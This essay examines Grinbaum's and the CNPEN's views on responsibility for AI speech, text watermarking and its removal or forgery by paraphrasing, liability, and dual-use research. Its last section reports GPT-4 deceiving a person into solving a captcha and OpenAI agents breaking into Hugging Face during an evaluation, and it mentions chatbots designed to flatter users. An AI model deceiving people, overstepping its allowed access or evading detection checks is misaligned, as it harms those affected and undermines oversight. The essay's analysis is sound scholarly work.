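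Grinbaum's own remarks on ChatGPT make the problem worse. He writes that if chance played no part in its answers, it would always give the same answer to the same question, and if chance played too large a part, it would be incomprehensible. An intermediate amount best imitates human free will. Chance here makes a machine look more like a person, whereas in "Les robots et le mal" it was supposed to make one look less like a moral agent.

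He can reply with good reason that users do not see the draw. His 2019 argument required them to believe that the machine had chosen at random, and a fluent answer gives them no reason to think so. Each draw also selects only one token. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 200 steps, the model will choose it every time in only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its replies. Chance will change the wording of the other 87%, but nearly all of them may give the same advice, which is what people judge.

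So the example of chatbots refutes the simple version of the remedy, in which chance inside the machine is enough, but not the version in which users know about the random draw. An experimenter could test the second version by showing two groups the same insulting reply and telling one group that the program had picked it at random from several. Grinbaum's theory predicts that this group would blame the chatbot less, though they might well blame whoever had put the insult among the options.

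## Who answers for what a machine says, and which risks come first?

If language models are asemantic, as Grinbaum believes, their words can mislead or hurt a reader even though nobody meant them. In 2022 Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore proposed that any sufficiently long machine-generated text should carry a watermark, a hidden but detectable pattern that shows where it came from. They argue that people are responsible for what they write, whereas a model doesn't understand words at all. Readers will not trust a newspaper article by an AI system as they trust a journalist's, or hold anyone accountable for it in the same way. A teacher can learn little about a student's critical thinking from an essay written with such software.

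They support the proposal with the legend of Jeremiah's golem, which asks to be undone, and they read that request as a warning to the industry too. If the confusion between people and machines grows, the technology may be abandoned or get a bad name, so the watermark is meant to protect AI as well as the people who read its output.

In this argument, how a text was produced and who answers for it are nearly the same question. But if a journalist has a model draft an article, then checks every fact and signs it, the text carries a watermark and the journalist still answers for every word. An unmarked text may come from a person or from a model whose developer left the watermark out. A watermark is evidence of origin, and someone still has to work out who is responsible. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves call the watermark a minimum, which will not stop chatbots from manipulating emotions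 or spreading fake news.

### An "o" every 64 characters

Their method comes from a failed piece of biblical scholarship. In 1994 three researchers reported that letters at equal distances in the Hebrew text of Genesis spelled out information about rabbis who lived many centuries later. Critics then found patterns that looked just as significant in *War and Peace*, because anyone who tries enough letters and distances will find some. But if a developer fixes the letter and the distance in advance, a long match is very unlikely to be an accident. One of the paper's examples repeats the letters "GPT" at intervals of 256 characters, and another puts an "o" every 64 characters.

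A text of 1,280 characters, or about 200 words, has 1,280 / 64 = 20 marked positions. If "o" makes up about 6% of the characters in ordinary English, counting spaces, the probability of finding it at all 20 by chance is

0.06²⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁵

Even a reader who does not know where to start counting and tries all 64 starting points will almost never wrongly accuse a human author.

Editing can hide the code, and paraphrasing destroys it. If someone inserts a comma at character 300, the first four marks stay in place and the other sixteen move one character to the right. A simple checker finds the first four and perhaps one more by luck. A better one also tries starting one character later and recovers the other sixteen. But a normal edit changes something in most sentences, and a sentence holds only one or two marks. A single "o" in the right place doesn't show that the text was marked, because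 an "o" falls there by chance about one time in seventeen.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis say that models will have "no trouble" writing text that meets the requirement, but they report no test of this. They wanted a code that an attentive reader could check without a secret key, and they criticised earlier schemes that only insiders could read. The drawback is that anyone who can read the mark also knows what to remove.

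In 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues took a statistical approach in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks a token, the program uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

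Suppose that half the vocabulary is green each time. An ordinary text of 200 tokens should then contain about 100 green ones. If the checker finds 140, the excess is

*z* = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. In the simplest version, an inserted token affects only its own colour and that of the next token, so the mark survives light editing far better than the letter code does. It works badly when only one continuation is plausible, as in a famous quotation, because the bonus then has almost no effect.

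Heavier editing is still a problem. Sadasivan and colleagues showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (also 2023) that a paraphrasing program could get watermarked text past the detector, and that an attacker could learn enough about the green lists to write text by hand that the detector would attribute to the model. For Grinbaum's purposes, forging a watermark is worse than removing one, because someone could write a libel and have it attributed to a company's chatbot, hiding the person who meant it.

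The law has nevertheless moved toward his position. According to Puel (2026), in *Pouvons-nous encore marquer les machines ?*, the European Union's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make their models' output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced an invisible watermark for text by Claude. Puel lists open questions, including whether the mark makes answers worse, how well it resists removal, and whether it mainly helps laboratories keep machine-written text out of their training data. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had mentioned this last use in 2022 as a technical reason for watermarks, alongside their ethical one.

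### Manipulation without a manipulator

The CNPEN had asked for a legal duty of this kind in its 2023 opinion on generative AI. It wanted watermarks that resist attack and work with a common checker, whichever company's system wrote the text, but admitted that these two aims are hard to reconcile. Without a common checker, ordinary readers would need a separate detector from each company.

Grinbaum was one of the opinion's three co-rapporteurs, with Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers, and the opinion cites his watermark paper. He and Adomaitis list him as first author when they cite the committee's 2021 opinion on chatbots. He clearly had a larger role on these subjects than an ordinary member. But both opinions are collective texts, and his own position on responsibility is somewhat different.

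The 2023 opinion has a section on "user manipulation without responsibility". The committee argues that a chatbot can manipulate people who know it is a machine, even when its designers have no malicious intent and cannot predict its answers. Users may feel less competent than the machine, or believe it cares about them and tell it secrets. Advice from a system with no grounding in the physical world may also reinforce a user's existing psychological problem.

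Manipulation ordinarily requires a manipulator, so someone has to answer for these effects. The committee rules out holding the machine responsible, because a language model never becomes a moral agent or a legal person, and users who blame it are projecting moral qualities onto it. According to the 2021 opinion, human responsibility has to be shared case by case among the user, the developer and the manufacturer, depending on the technical details and what each did. The 2023 text repeats this rule but adds a firmer recommendation that the providers of foundation models (large models on which others build applications) and the companies that deploy those applications be legally accountable. Moral responsibility extends to the designers and developers.

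The difference matters to someone who has suffered harm. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot, which runs on another company's model, recommends a dangerous dose. Under the 2023 recommendation, the customer can turn to both the pharmacy and the model's provider. If the law only divides responsibility case by case, the customer may first have to find out whether the fault lay in the training data, the filter or the wording of the question. The companies hold most of that information, a difficulty the committee notes in its discussion of European liability law.

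Under the opinion, designers should also have their models tested for dangerous behaviour before release, possibly by an independent team, and publish the results with the model. They should use filters to discourage users from attributing an inner life to the model. But the committee also tells them not to "over-police" models and to alter the generated language no more than necessary. It gives no rule for deciding when such a filter becomes over-policing.

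### Parents and manufacturers

Grinbaum's own position is clearest in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023), which states who did what. The two contributed equally to the section on shared responsibility, and Grinbaum conceived the recommendations, which Adomaitis edited.

Like the CNPEN, the recommendations state that digital agents cannot assume responsibility. They add that a user should never perceive a chatbot as a responsible person, "even by projection". Grinbaum cites *Les robots et le mal* for this, but he draws only on its account of the problem, not on its solution, which was to use chance to release the machine from judgement. The recommendations instead call for written criteria that divide responsibility among developers, users and everyone in between, in terms that lawyers and laypeople can follow.

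In the paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis are more lenient toward manufacturers than the committee is. They object to the proposed European AI Liability Directive, which they say would have made a manufacturer responsible for every output, even one it could not have intended. (The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.) They want to spread some of the manufacturer's burden along the chain of people who contributed to the damage. They also say researchers should not be liable for everything their system might do in the future. Their model is the limited responsibility that parents have for their children.

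This argument has some merit. In the paper's own example, a knife maker does not answer for every stabbing, and a researcher who publishes a model has little control over what a stranger does with a modified copy. A company that must answer for every sentence its model produces will also filter heavily, and Grinbaum fears that this would keep models in "eternal childspeak".

But the comparison with parents doesn't justify reducing the maker's responsibility. Parents become less responsible as a child grows up because the child becomes able to answer for their own actions. On Grinbaum's view, a language model never will. If its maker's share of responsibility shrinks, another person has to take on the rest, most likely the user or the victim. A company can also retrain its model, add a filter or withdraw the model from sale, so the company looks much more like a manufacturer with a defective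 product than a parent with an adult child.

Much of this dispute comes from treating liability as blame. A court can make a company pay for damage the company neither intended nor foresaw, simply because it was best placed to prevent the damage or insure against it. That would not make the company morally guilty or the model a moral agent. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency in language models, concludes, like Grinbaum, that such systems should not be held morally responsible. Someone who accepts this conclusion can still support strict liability for the systems' makers.

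### Dangerous research

The 2023 paper also widens Grinbaum's subject beyond what chatbots do to their users, to dual-use research of concern, which could bring large benefits but could also threaten public health or national security, for example. The standard cases come from biology. In 2012 scientists published work in which they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. They said the work would help protect the public from a pandemic, while critics thought the scientists had created the danger themselves.

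Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose treating research on powerful language models the same way. They find a digital counterpart for each of the seven categories that American biosecurity advisers use. For example, research that weakens immunity corresponds to models that outpace fact-checking and watermarks, and research that lets a germ infect new hosts corresponds to cheap models that give more people the means to mount an attack. They consider nuclear technology a poorer comparison because uranium and plutonium are rare and closely monitored, whereas small laboratories can reproduce a capable model at low cost.

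Some of these counterparts are loose. For example, "Enhances the susceptibility of a host population" becomes people's growing dependence on AI-generated content, a criterion that search engines might also meet. Grinbaum's motifs are similarly loose, although Adomaitis conceived this part of the paper. The comparison is useful on one point: a developer's good intentions do not guarantee that the research is safe.

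Grinbaum conceived the unusually frank discussion of the limits of this framework, which was borrowed from the control of dangerous viruses. Experts cannot agree on the benefits and risks, and people can manipulate the calculation. Biologists found it hard to work with guidelines that covered "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios. Governments enforced the rules largely through research funding, but private companies pay for most of the work on large models. He still values the label for its political symbolism, as a public acknowledgement that these models affect all of society.

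### General AI and the pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. Grinbaum and Adomaitis place this call among similar appeals, including the short moratorium on genetic engineering that scientists proposed at the Asilomar conference in 1975. They expect research and ambitious innovation to continue regardless. Yet the history they recount includes a serious interruption, when the United States froze federal funding for some virus research and lifted the freeze in 2017 only after publishing rules. Grinbaum's point about private money is a better reason to doubt that a pause on AI could be enforced, but it doesn't show that a pause would be unwise.

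The paper briefly mentions claims of existential risk from AI, without defending or refuting them. It puts them under the heading of "apocalyptic projections", next to estimates that nuclear war could set civilisation back centuries. In his discussion of the framework's limits, Grinbaum adds that nobody can make realistic risk evaluations far into the future. He is concerned there about the long-term effect on language, because models carry cultural values that will slowly influence their users. The announced themes of his lecture in December 2025 were still trust, language and the human condition.

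The CNPEN was blunter in the opinion he helped to draft. It argued that when the leaders of companies such as OpenAI and Google talk about general AI that would equal or surpass human intelligence, they feed both hopes and fears. Such talk, it said, draws attention away from concrete problems towards an "unattainable but still fascinating horizon" and strengthens the companies' position in debates on regulation.

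The committee may well be right about the companies' interests, but a company can profit from a prediction that turns out to be true. The opinion also offers no argument for the word "unattainable", which was rash in 2023 and is harder to defend now. Uncertainty about the distant future is a poor reason to put extreme risks last, because nobody can know that a probability is negligible without being able to estimate it.

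### Talking and acting

Grinbaum and the committee clearly give most of their attention to the harms of speech, namely manipulation, falsehood and emotional harm, though neither publishes a numbered ranking of risks. As an example of falsehood, the committee quotes a conversation in which Google's LaMDA chatbot correctly answered that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the Moon, but a few questions later said he had brought back samples of Moon rock.

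A French commission on generative AI and vulnerability has since addressed emotional harm, delivering its report to the president on 10 November 2026, according to Gènéthique's *Rapport de la commission « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). The report, which the Élysée published, describes emotional attachment to AI as a "one-sided projection" and warns that the boundary between humans and machines is fading. This language is very close to Grinbaum's, but it isn't quite independent support for his, because two of the commission's members, Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski, had served with him on the CNPEN. The commission also argues that design choices increase the risks to mental health, and it treats flattery as a powerful way to keep users engaged. If a company has designed its system to flatter users, "projection" describes only the user's part in the attachment, and the case for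 limiting the manufacturer's responsibility is weaker.

But the focus on speech leaves a serious gap, because machines now also act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

The 2023 opinion describes an early case of the problem, in which GPT-4 pretended to be a visually impaired person so that an internet user would solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. The committee wrote that this created "the illusion" of lying. That may be right, but the user did solve the puzzle. CEA, Grinbaum's employer, raised a similar question in its 2026 explainer on the July incident, *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* ("Are large language models (also) hackers?"). Grinbaum could reasonably call the word "hackers" a projection,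 but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

His account of responsibility needs some adjustment for such cases. He assumes that a user at the end of the chain reads the machine's words, projects meaning onto them and may share the blame for what follows. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents and did not contribute to the damage by projecting meaning onto their words. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so it bears almost all the responsibility.
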